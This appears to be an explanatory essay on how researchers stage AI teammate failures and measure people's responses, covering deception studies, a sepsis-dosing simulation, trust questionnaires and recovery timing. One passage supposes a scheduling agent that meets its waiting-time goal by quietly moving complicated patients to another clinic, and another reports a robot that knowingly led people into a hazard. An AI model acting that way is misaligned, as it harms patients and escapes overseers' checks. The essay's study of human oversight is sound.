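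A language model could answer those questions, but the drone laboratory's pilots were designed before today's models existed. Harrison and colleagues wrote in 2024 that systems like ChatGPT were not yet good enough to replace human teammates. This is out of date for a typed conversation about altitudes and waypoints, where a current model could probably fill the pilot's role. But it would be hard to make the model fail in the same way for everyone. A researcher could instruct it to misunderstand the third target, but its wording would vary between teams, and it might abandon the misunderstanding when one participant argued but not when another did. As a compromise, the model could write the messages while a script controls the aircraft and the timing of failures.

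| Source of the teammate's behaviour | Control over failures | Believability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden human | High, if the person keeps to the script | Depends on a deception | As good as the researchers' knowledge of how such an AI fails |
| Fixed script | Highest | Good for one-way advice, poor once people ask questions | Low for a teammate, higher for an adviser |
| Working rule-based agent | The code is repeatable, but events depend on what participants do | No deception needed | Real errors, but only those of that agent |
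| Language model | Lowest, because replies vary | No deception needed | Closest to the AI that people now use |

Having a hidden human play the AI teammate is still one of the best ways to compare how teams respond to one particular failure, but researchers need a working AI system to find out which failures to stage.

### Whether participants believe the deception

The best evidence on whether participants believe their teammate is an AI comes from a different task. Schecter and colleagues had 168 people work in small teams over Zoom with an "AI teammate" called Vero. Vero appeared as an animated shape, and 23 hidden humans took turns playing it, speaking in their own voices. Afterwards, about 92% of participants said Vero was most likely a technology.

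An introductory video included a clip of a Google assistant booking a haircut by phone, to persuade people that a machine could talk like a human. The video also claimed that Vero was highly classified, to explain why nobody had heard of it, and that it had many voices and accents, to explain why it sounded like a particular person. The actors playing Vero had scripted lines to fall back on, such as "That is not in my database."

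Participants gave several reasons for believing that Vero was an AI. About a quarter compared it to familiar products such as Siri or Alexa. Others mentioned its limited knowledge, or its generic and sometimes wrong answers. The actors passed as a machine partly by being unhelpful, so the method may work less well for imitating a very capable AI. Their accounts also suggest that many participants believed Vero was an AI. The actors most often described being treated politely, but some participants ignored Vero, insulted it or asked it silly questions to see what it would do.

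The 92% may be too high. Researchers had called Vero an AI throughout the session, and participants with doubts may have given the answer they thought was expected. Only 14 participants thought that Vero was human, which is too few to rule out a link between people's attitudes to technology and whether they believed Vero was an AI, though Schecter and colleagues conclude that there was none.

The figure doesn't apply directly to the drone pilot, which types instead of speaking, so there is less to conceal from participants. Neither Harrison and colleagues nor Johnson and colleagues report how many of their participants believed the story. The figure also predates ChatGPT, which appeared six months after Schecter and colleagues submitted their paper. People now readily believe that a machine can hold a conversation, but they may wonder why a supposedly advanced AI pilot struggles with abbreviations.

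What people believe about a teammate changes how they behave, even when the teammate is the same. Lematta describes an experiment by Demir and Cooke in which a human always played the drone pilot, but the researchers told some teams that the pilot was synthetic and others that the pilot was human. Teams that believed they had a synthetic pilot reported a lower workload, made more suggestions and liked the pilot more.

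The pilot was meant to behave the same way with both groups, so the label alone seems to have made the difference. The Wizard of Oz method suits this comparison especially well, because a real program would have trouble passing as a human colleague. But participants who see through the story can distort the results. If one in twelve did so, as with Vero, about four of the 44 people in the drone experiment would have thought they were correcting a person, and they could have been spread across as many as four of the 22 teams. Researchers can check for this by asking participants what they thought the pilot was, before revealing the deception, and repeating the analysis without the teams in which anyone guessed the truth.

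## Choosing the failures and when they occur

Researchers have to choose what kind of failure the AI teammate will have, how severe and how visible it is, when it first happens and how often. They also choose what to tell participants beforehand. Any of these choices can change the result, so a finding that people caught 80% of an AI's errors means little unless the study reports them.

Aviation researchers face the same choices when they study emergencies. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, classify events by severity, frequency and how much people expect them. They also predict that surprising events will become rarer and less alike as automation improves. But researchers who stage AI failures have mostly made them frequent and similar.

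### Severity and visibility

A severe, obvious failure produces a large effect, but that effect may be a poor guide to how people respond to milder failures. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness in human-agent teamwork*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people play two rounds of a computer game in which they and a robot carried boxes out of a house. The robot worked properly in the first round. In the second, which had 25 boxes to deliver, half of the participants had a robot programmed to break eight boxes, put four in the wrong place and fetch three out of order. These participants' average trust in the robot fell from 4.1 to 1.4 on a five-point scale, while the other group's stayed at about 4.

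Even a robot this bad affected their questionnaire answers much more than most of their behaviour. They took about 30 seconds to respond to the robot's calls for help, up from 15, while the other group became quicker. But they didn't ask the robot for help significantly less often, or carry significantly more boxes alone.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that several of their choices were arbitrary, including how many boxes the robot would break. They also couldn't fully control that number. Some boxes were light enough for a participant to carry alone, though slowly, and the robot could break one of these only if it was helping to carry it. A participant who stopped cooperating early therefore saw fewer failures than one who kept trying.

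Researchers often stage failures that are both serious and obvious, like the extreme doses in the sepsis study, which makes severity and visibility easy to confuse. But a misplaced decimal point can make a dose fatal and still be hard to notice, while a spelling mistake can be obvious and harmless. An experiment that compares only obvious, dangerous errors with subtle, minor ones can't show whether people stop the dangerous ones because they matter more or because they are easier to see.

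### Good and bad predictions in a nursing experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested an AI adviser whose predictions ranged from accurate to badly misleading. The university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the experiment. 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical patient cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

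For every case, participants saw the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers then varied what the AI added to this:

- nothing
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Morey, Rayo and Woods report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

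A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers measured changes in concern against how well participants told emergencies from other cases without AI. Suppose participants without AI rated emergencies 7 on average and other patients 4, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would then be a shift of 1.8 points in the right direction, while a 108% loss would be a shift of 3.2 points in the wrong direction, leaving an emergency patient with a lower rating than an ordinary one.

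The misleading predictions led people to misjudge even easy cases. The algorithm performed poorly on some patients whom nurses without AI easily judged correctly. When participants saw its wrong predictions for these patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

The annotations didn't stop participants from following wrong predictions. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data didn't support the prediction. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect than predictions alone. Researchers therefore can't assume that people will notice a failure just because the evidence of it is on the screen. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo says "swept everything else away". A less prominent prediction might have had less influence, which would be easy to test with the same cases.

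Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that participants didn't reliably recognise when the AI was wrong, and that the AI changed how they thought about the patients. They reject the explanation that participants made too little effort or knowingly left the decision to the AI. Concern ratings alone can't easily distinguish between these explanations, since someone who ignored the vital signs could give the same rating as someone who studied but misread them.

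### Testing people and AI together

The researchers use these results to argue for a method called Joint Activity Testing. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) lists two minimum requirements for an AI in safety-critical work: evaluators should measure the performance of people and AI together, and across the whole range of the AI's performance, from strong to weak. Morey, Rayo and Woods add that evaluators should separately consider the cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails, because an average can hide rare but severe errors.

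The midpoints of their figures are a 60% gain with accurate predictions and a 108% loss with misleading ones. If the AI were badly misleading in one case in 20 and very accurate in the rest, people would do about 52% better on average than without it. The average effect would stay positive until more than a third of the predictions were badly misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average would see a large benefit and wouldn't learn that its nurses did far worse with the AI in one case in 20.

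Testing the AI by itself would also miss the problem. In the experiment, nurses did not catch the AI's errors on certain patients, even though they judged the same patients well without help. An evaluator who tested only the AI might find that it does badly on these patients, but assume from the nurses' unaided performance that they would catch the errors.

The requirement to test weak performance is well supported, but the size of the loss is less certain than you might expect from the number of participants. The 462 participants made about 4,600 judgements, but all were about the same ten patients, and the predictions were badly misleading for only some of them. Different patients or different errors could produce a much smaller loss or a larger one. Evaluators using this method need a wide range of cases as well as many participants.

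The researchers also warn against simply correcting each failure that a test reveals, because no test covers every situation and a correction can introduce new faults. They would rather evaluators focus on helping people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. That priority is reasonable for nurses but demanding for researchers, who have to stage failures that resemble ones they haven't thought of.

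### What participants expect

People who know that a failure is coming deal with it better. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release, describes an experiment by the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator with emergencies such as an engine failure. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in ways they hadn't met before.

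If Casner and colleagues had tested only the familiar versions of the emergencies, they would have concluded that the pilots' training worked perfectly. But their comparison does not show how much of the pilots' difficulty came from surprise and how much from the unfamiliar form of the emergency.

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) tested surprise more directly. Twenty airline pilots faced the same aerodynamic stall twice, once announced and once unannounced, and some had the unannounced stall first. In a stall the wings lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. All the pilots had practised recovering from a stall in the simulator shortly beforehand.

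To make the stall surprising, the researchers told the pilots that the second part of the session would cover illusions about the aircraft's motion. As the unannounced stall began, they asked the pilots to rate how sick they felt, using a scale displayed low in the cockpit.

| | Stall announced | Stall unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the nose first | 16 of 20 pilots | 6 of 20 |
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
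| Responded adequately to the stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |

No pilot followed the procedure better in the unannounced stall than in the announced one. The question about sickness drew the pilots' eyes away from their instruments, which probably explains part of the slower response, and Landman and colleagues caution against reading too much into the timing. Surprise made the pilots depart from the procedure, but they all recovered adequately in both conditions.

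Landman and colleagues also checked that the deception had worked. The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 for the unannounced stall and 1.4 for the announced one. Landman and colleagues note that Casner and colleagues reported no such check.

Neither experiment involved an AI teammate, but studies of AI failures face the same difficulty. If researchers tell participants that an AI sometimes makes mistakes, they measure how well people catch errors after a warning. Even without a warning, volunteers in a study of AI may well suspect that the AI will fail. Researchers could use Landman's approach, presenting the study as a test of something else, such as the screen layout, and explaining the deception afterwards. But this works only for the first failure, because participants then know what to look for.

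### First and repeated failures

Researchers often use several failures per participant, as in the drone experiments. The participants have changed by the time the later failures occur, so those failures aren't simply repetitions of the first.

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, studied repeated failures in an online warehouse simulation. A robot picked ten boxes, one at a time, and participants approved or rejected each by comparing its serial number with the one on a monitor. They divided 400 participants equally between five versions of the robot. One version made no errors, and the other four picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth attempts. Of those four, one made no comment on its errors, one apologised after each error, one denied responsibility and one promised to do better.

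Participants rated their trust before and after each error. Each error reduced trust compared with the robot that made none. But trust fell slightly less after the second error than after the first, and the change after the third didn't differ significantly from the change after the first. Averaging across the three errors would hide the smaller drop after the second. The regular spacing is also a problem because a participant who noticed the pattern could have predicted the error at box nine.

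Apologies worked better with participants who had said, before the task, that the robot seemed capable of feelings. Denials showed a similar but less certain pattern, and promises showed none. Esterwood and Robert argue that apologies and denials can remain effective after several errors if people see the robot this way.

University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) reports a less hopeful result from a related experiment by the same researchers. In it, 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or made a promise. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored the robot's trustworthiness in participants' eyes. Both results can be right, because an apology can limit the damage to trust without undoing all of it.

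It's also unclear that the warehouse robot should regain people's trust, since it picked the wrong box three times in ten whether or not it apologised. Esterwood and Robert warn that a persuasive apology from a robot that can't improve may lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. For a study of safety, it is more useful to measure whether participants check the next box, which an experiment can do directly.

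They excluded and replaced 296 people who failed attention checks, about 43% of the total. This precaution is sensible for studying trust, but it would be a problem in a study of whether people notice an AI's errors, because it would remove many of the people most likely to miss them.

For studying overreliance, a late first failure is usually better than an early one, because people need time to start relying on the AI. Centeio Jorge's participants completed a whole round with a reliable robot before it began to fail, so they had a reason to rely on it. An error in the first minute would instead test how people treat an AI they know nothing about.

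### How often the AI fails

In most of these experiments, the AI fails far more often than would be acceptable in a real product. The warehouse robot was wrong 30% of the time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on decision support for medical emergencies, gave each of its 35 participants 12 AI recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong. The drone pilot made a mistake of its own at about one target in 12.

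A high failure rate can make people's caution look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose doctors stop 83% of an AI's unsafe recommendations and 29% of its safe ones, as they did in one experiment. If 1,000 of 3,000 recommendations are unsafe, the doctors stop 830 unsafe ones and 580 safe ones, so about 59% of their stops are justified.

Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is unsafe. Out of 3,000, the doctors would stop two or three unsafe recommendations and about 870 safe ones, so about 0.3% of their stops would be justified. In general, if a share q of recommendations is unsafe, the share of justified stops is 0.83q / (0.83q + 0.29(1 − q)), where 0.83 and 0.29 are the shares of unsafe and safe recommendations that the doctors stop.

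| Share of recommendations that are unsafe | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 59% |
| 1 in 10 | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |

The doctors behave the same way in every row, but in the bottom row they make about 350 stops for each one that prevents an unsafe treatment. For half of their stops to be justified at that failure rate, while still catching 83% of the unsafe recommendations, they could stop only about one in 1,200 safe recommendations.

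Real doctors would probably not keep stopping 29% of safe recommendations. After repeatedly finding that the AI had been right, they would start to trust it when unsure, and would then stop fewer unsafe recommendations too. If they stopped 2% of safe recommendations and 50% of unsafe ones, for example, a larger share of stops would be justified (about 2.4%), but the share of unsafe recommendations reaching patients would rise from 17% to 50%.

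Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical model of such judgements, suggests that the change could be much larger. In the model's simplest form, each recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the doctor, who stops those that look suspicious enough. When a third of recommendations are unsafe, the original rates are the best choice for a doctor who considers missing an unsafe recommendation about 2.7 times as bad as stopping a safe one. If only one recommendation in 1,000 is unsafe and nothing else changes, the same doctor's best choice is to stop almost nothing and catch fewer than one in 1,000 of the unsafe recommendations.

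Few doctors would go that far. Many would consider a missed overdose hundreds of times worse than a needless stop, which would justify more caution. The calculation also assumes that doctors examine each recommendation as carefully as before, but they might not, since checking takes effort and rarely finds anything.

Research on visual search has found that people miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in X-ray images of bags, when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Looking for a weapon in a picture is much simpler than judging an AI's advice, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the direction probably does. An experiment in which the AI fails a third of the time is therefore likely to overestimate the share of errors people would catch if it failed once in 1,000 uses.

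Testing this with an AI teammate takes a lot of time. If each warehouse box took 30 seconds, a participant would need more than eight hours to check 1,000 boxes and encounter a single error. With one error in 100 boxes, a session would take a feasible 50 minutes, but each participant would provide only one observation, so the researcher would need many more people. A good compromise would be to randomly assign participants to failure rates such as one in three, one in ten and one in 100, and compare how they respond to an identical error at the end. If people catch far fewer errors at one in 100 than at one in three, researchers shouldn't apply results from the frequent-failure group to a reliable system.

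### Generative AI and agents with the wrong goal

Generative AI makes more errors on some kinds of cases than on others. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a test of ChatGPT Health on 60 patient scenarios, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or access to transport. The tool generally recognised clear-cut emergencies, but it underestimated the urgency of more than half of the cases doctors judged to be emergencies. For instance, it handled strokes correctly but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to seek an evaluation within a day or two.

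How often a user sees the tool fail therefore depends on the user's cases. If one question in 50 concerned an emergency and the tool underestimated half of these emergencies, one question in 100 would get a dangerously reassuring answer. A researcher who scatters errors at random over a set of cases would miss this pattern. A more realistic simulation would make the AI reliable on routine cases and textbook emergencies, but wrong on the less obvious emergencies, where people also need the most help.

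The tool also often mentioned the dangerous findings in its explanation but still gave the wrong advice. This failure would be worth staging because participants could catch it by reading the whole answer. They may still miss it, since participants in the nursing experiment followed the prediction even when the annotations beside it didn't support it. But a contradiction in plain sentences may be easier to notice than one between a red bar and a chart.

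Users can also contribute to the error. In the triage test, the tool's advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the patient's symptoms. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that what clinicians tell an AI can steer it towards accurate or harmful advice. A fixed script leaves out the user's influence, but researchers could first use live conversations to find out which errors people provoke, then script one of those errors for every participant.

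An AI agent, which carries out a series of actions by itself, can also fail by pursuing the wrong objective. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent is meant to reduce waiting times, and does so by moving the most complicated patients to another clinic's list. Each booking is valid, so someone who checks the bookings one at a time would find nothing wrong. There is no obvious moment when the agent breaks down, so a researcher who stages this failure has to decide in advance when a careful person could first notice it.

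People may also judge such a failure differently from an ordinary mistake. In one simulated military mission, a robot or virtual human led participants into a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting the error repaired participants' view of its ability, benevolence and integrity, but admitting the deliberate choice repaired only their view of its ability. A trust game experiment found less difference between kinds of violation, so it isn't clear how general this result is. Both experiments also used a single partner whose behaviour was much simpler than that of an agent that takes hundreds of steps between human checks.

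Research on working agents has barely addressed these questions. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports on systems that met its criteria for agentic AI, but only two of the reports evaluated nurses and AI working together in live use. It found no empirical evaluation of accountability or redress after an AI-related error, and it calls for future studies to include the response to failure.

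## Measuring how people respond

When an AI teammate fails, people have to notice the failure, act on it and recover from it. If researchers record only whether the team succeeded, they can't distinguish a team that missed the failure from one that noticed it but chose the wrong remedy. The first team may need a better display, and the second may need training or more control over the AI.

| Stage | Common measures | How they can mislead |
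|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Where people look, whether they flag an error, whether they ask for help | People can look straight at an error without recognising it |
| Acting | Whether people follow, stop or override the AI, and how far its advice moves their own answer | High agreement may only mean that the AI was usually right |
| Recovering | Whether the team completes the task, and how long it takes to return to normal | A team that never noticed the failure can look as if it recovered at once |

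### Why trust questionnaires aren't enough

Questionnaires are much cheaper than these measures, and some work well for their purpose. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use generative AI, describes a trust questionnaire with only three items. Its scores predicted whether people intended to rely on a system, and changed when researchers made the system more or less trustworthy. But according to the review, a high or low trust score can't by itself show that someone has good judgement.

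Trust also predicts decisions poorly. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants said whether they approved of an expert's opinion, talked to an AI, and then decided again. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted the second decision, and only weakly, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21 compared with 0.48 for the participant's first decision.

People can rely more on a source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because they found it socially easier to turn to. A researcher using their trust ratings to predict where they would go for help would have picked the wrong source.

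In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. They describe trust as a broad impression of a system, whereas reliance varies from case to case. A trust rating given at the end of a session covers the whole session, so it can't show what the person did in the one case where the AI failed.

Questionnaires still help explain behaviour. If a doctor follows a wrong dose, one may help show whether the doctor believed in it or was only in a hurry. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) combines behavioural measures with a questionnaire. Participants flagged errors in an AI's reasoning, said whether they agreed with its verdict, and rated how far they would trust it with similar judgements. This can reveal people who spot an error but accept the conclusion anyway. However, asking people to flag errors also warns them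 that there may be some, much as announcing a stall prepared the airline pilots for it.

### The intensive-care simulation

Festor and colleagues recorded what doctors looked at and what they did when an AI adviser recommended a dangerous dose. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors, 17 of them with less than five years' experience in the specialty, each saw six simulated patients with sepsis in a session of about an hour. The patient was a mannequin with a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave only standard answers to questions.

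After assessing the patient, the doctor prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor also rated their confidence and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves). A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses with four explanations, such as which patient data had most influenced the recommendation. The doctor said how far they agreed and prescribed again.

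Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. This question separates doses the doctor thinks would harm the patient from those the doctor would merely have set differently.

Each doctor received six invented recommendations, four safe and two unsafe, giving 228 trials in total (152 safe and 76 unsafe). One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The first recommendation was always safe, so that doctors had some reason to trust the AI before it failed.

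#### What the doctors looked at

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings from eye-tracking glasses worn by doctors. It counted fixations, the moments when the eye holds still on something. Only 19 of the 38 doctors had usable recordings, because the glasses sometimes failed to find a doctor's pupils, failed calibration or lost their connection.

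The AI screen drew 37% more fixations when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962) than when it was safe (704), which suggests that doctors noticed something unusual. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference. The doctors didn't look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after unsafe advice, which they might have done if they were trying to work out why the AI had gone wrong.

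Festor and colleagues conclude that explanations may not protect people from unsafe advice, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. For a given patient, the researchers showed the same explanations with the safe and unsafe doses, so they didn't test whether an explanation that exposed the error would have attracted more attention. Doctors may also recognise that an extreme dose is wrong without an explanation.

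On average, the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. But their ratings of the four types of explanation didn't correlate with how long they looked at each one. Looking time isn't a perfect measure of usefulness either, because people can take in a simple chart faster than a block of text.

Only six of the 19 doctors with usable recordings (32%) were senior, compared with 55% of all participants. Festor and colleagues saw no evidence that losing half the recordings had biased the sample, but with so few senior doctors, the gaze results mainly describe junior ones. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong link between how often doctors looked at the AI's advice and how much it influenced them. Gaze data can be used to show that an error attracted attention, but in this study they couldn't be used to identify who would follow the advice.

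#### What the doctors did

Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% and 29%. The 92% also includes cases where a doctor would not have stopped an unsafe dose but had asked for senior help.

The abstract's two figures aren't comparable, because the 29% leaves out requests for help. Doctors wanted help in 36% of the safe trials. The share of safe recommendations that they either stopped or referred to a senior colleague is therefore between 36% and 65%, depending on how often they did both.

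Doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. They asked for help with seven of the other 13 and let six through without asking. Festor and colleagues reasonably assume that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the seven, but no senior colleague arrived in the simulation, and one might not be available on a real ward at night.

People also ask for help for reasons other than the AI's advice. Doctors wanted help in 40% of trials before they had seen any recommendation, and in 57% after unsafe advice. The increase is better evidence that they sensed something wrong than the 57% alone. Junior doctors asked for help in 70% of trials and senior doctors in 28%. The juniors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations (79%) than the seniors, but the difference was not statistically significant.

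In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors (5%), both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. This figure slightly understates the nurse's influence, because doctors who had already accepted the dose could not be persuaded to accept it. If doctors had stopped 83% of these recommendations too, the nurse persuaded two of the roughly 32 who could have switched, or 6%. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for an accurate estimate. A colleague whom the doctor knew, and who could answer objections freely, might also be more persuasive.

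#### Conditions that could flatter the result

Nagendran and colleagues deliberately chose extreme errors to find a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. The unsafe doses were well outside the range of ordinary disagreement between doctors. Among the 19 doctors with gaze recordings, the first vasopressor dose differed from the group's average by 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute. After unsafe advice, their final doses were still 0.30 away from the AI's.

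The doctors also had no time pressure and no other patients waiting. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it in live use. A hospital that had bought such a system would probably introduce it with more enthusiasm, and doctors might then check it less.

The procedure may have made the doctors more careful. They had to commit to their own dose before seeing the AI's, which gave them something to compare it with, and were then asked directly whether to stop it. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed ask people for their own answer first, because researchers can't otherwise measure how the AI changed it. But the review's list of techniques that improve reliance includes ones that make people think harder before accepting advice, so asking for an answer first may also reduce overreliance.

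However, the doctors were not used to prescribing hourly doses, which might have made a wrong one harder to spot. Intensive-care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the dose. On balance, the conditions still favoured the doctors. The 83% is a reasonable estimate of how often they catch a glaring error when they have the time and a reason to look for it, though it is uncertain because the study included so few doctors.

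### How far advice moves a decision

Whether a doctor would stop a dose is a yes-or-no measure. Festor and colleagues also calculated how far the AI's advice moved each doctor's own prescription, using a standard formula from research on advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A weight of 0 means that the person kept their first answer, and 1 means that they fully adopted the advice. Suppose a doctor first prescribes 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 300, and the doctor settles on 150. The weight is (150 − 100) / (300 − 100), or 0.25, so the doctor moved a quarter of the way to the AI's dose.

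The formula needs the first answer because, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains, a final answer close to the AI's may reflect a large change or none at all. For example, a doctor who ends at 290 ml may have started at 100 ml or at 290 ml.

The formula breaks down when the first answer is already close to the advice, because it then divides by a very small number.

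| First dose (ml/hour) | AI's dose | Final dose | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 150 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 300 | 110 | 0.05 |
| 290 | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| 290 | 300 | 310 | 2 |
| 290 | 300 | 280 | −1 |
| 300 | 300 | 310 | Undefined |

A change of 10 ml an hour, which would rarely matter to a patient, gives a weight of 0.05 when the AI's dose is far from the person's own and 1 or −1 when the two are close. A few of these close cases can distort an average.

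A common remedy is to replace weights below 0 with 0 and weights above 1 with 1, as in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015). This removes values outside this range, but it still counts a trivial adjustment as complete adoption. It also gives people who move away from the advice the same 0 as people who ignore it.

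Researchers can instead exclude cases where the first answer and the advice are too close. In a study of AI failures, this would mostly discard safe advice, because safe doses tend to resemble what doctors prescribe. The remaining safe cases would be the unusual ones in which the doctor and the AI disagreed, so comparing them with the unsafe cases could be misleading.

Fitting a single weight to all the cases together is often better. The simplest method multiplies each person's change by the gap between their first answer and the advice, sums the products, and divides by the sum of the squared gaps. For the first and fourth rows of the table, averaging the two weights gives 1.13, which would suggest that doctors overshoot the AI's advice. The fitted weight is (50 × 200 + 20 × 10) / (200² + 10²), or 0.25, because the case with the larger gap counts for much more. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026),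 in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, fitted a rule of this general kind in a forecasting experiment with 69 people. When participants had advice from two AI systems, they kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first forecast. In a study of failures, researchers should fit safe and unsafe advice separately, or the extreme unsafe doses will dominate the result.

None of these remedies captures the effect of advice that only reassures people. In one experiment, Schultze and colleagues had students estimate the distances between European capitals, then showed them advice that differed from their estimates by 5% to 75%. When the advice was closest, the students kept their first estimate about 80% of the time but became more confident in it. If a doctor and an AI choose the same dangerous dose, the doctor may feel surer of it, but a measure of how much the doctor changed the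 dose would not detect this.

In the intensive-care study, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, although doctors were almost three times as likely to stop the unsafe ones. The average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, although fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice. Some doctors may therefore have refused the dangerous dose but still moved their own prescription part of the way towards it. In one patient scenario, unsafe advice clearly influenced prescriptions, but the effect wasn't apparent among doctors who had not asked for help, so the AI seems to have most influenced the doctors who were unsure.

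#### Whether people were right to follow

The weight of advice also doesn't show whether a person was right to change their answer. When a task has a correct answer, researchers can check this by comparing it with the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The AI misled the person |
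| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI corrected the person |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejected good advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The AI failed to help, but may have changed nothing |

Many studies count both the first and last rows as overreliance. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 cases. People start with the same wrong answer in 20 of them and keep it. They start with the right answer in the other 80, but switch to the AI's wrong answer in ten. On the usual count, they over-relied on the AI in 30% of all cases, but it misled them in only 12.5% of the cases where they had been right. The 30% figure is a better guide to how many errors get through, and the 12.5% figure is a better guide to how many the AI causes.

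Festor and colleagues could not classify their doctors' answers in this way, because sepsis doses have no agreed right answer.

### Measuring a team's recovery

The intensive-care study ended once the doctor chose a dose. The dose didn't affect the mannequin's condition, so the doctors had nothing to recover from. Recovery matters more when the AI teammate has already acted, for example when an AI drone pilot has left the target too soon.

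The simplest measure is the time from the failure until the team is working normally again. Lematta, Graham and colleagues, in *Resilience in Human–AI–Robot Teams* (2021), timed recovery in three-person teams on reconnaissance missions in the computer game Minecraft. When they cut one vehicle's view to three blocks, one team took 278 seconds to recover and another took 841. The researchers had picked these two teams as examples of a good and a bad response, so the gap doesn't show how much teams usually differ.

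To time a recovery, someone has to decide when the team is back to normal, which can be difficult when several people and machines are working at once. Counting messages, as in the drone studies, shows how much people communicate but not when their way of working changes. Researchers at Arizona State University have tried to detect that change automatically and tested their method in a simulated space mission.

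#### The space mission

Cooke and colleagues based the scenario on interviews with nine people, including three astronauts. The scenario linked mission control on Earth with a lunar colony, the International Space Station, spacecraft orbiting the Moon and Mars, and a Mars rover. Eight people acted it out from a script. One wore a virtual-reality headset to play an astronaut who drifts away from the station, and another used Lego to rebuild damaged equipment after a simulated asteroid strike. A radio system recorded who spoke to whom and when, and other sensors recorded vehicle movements and two participants' heart rates.

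The researchers combined these signals into one description of the whole system for every second, called its state. For example, one state might be "the lunar crew is talking to the orbiter and the rover is still". They then measured how varied the states had been over the previous 60 seconds, using a quantity from information theory called entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the 60 seconds that the system spent in a particular state. The sum covers every state that occurred, and the result is in bits. The following example is invented and includes only radio traffic.

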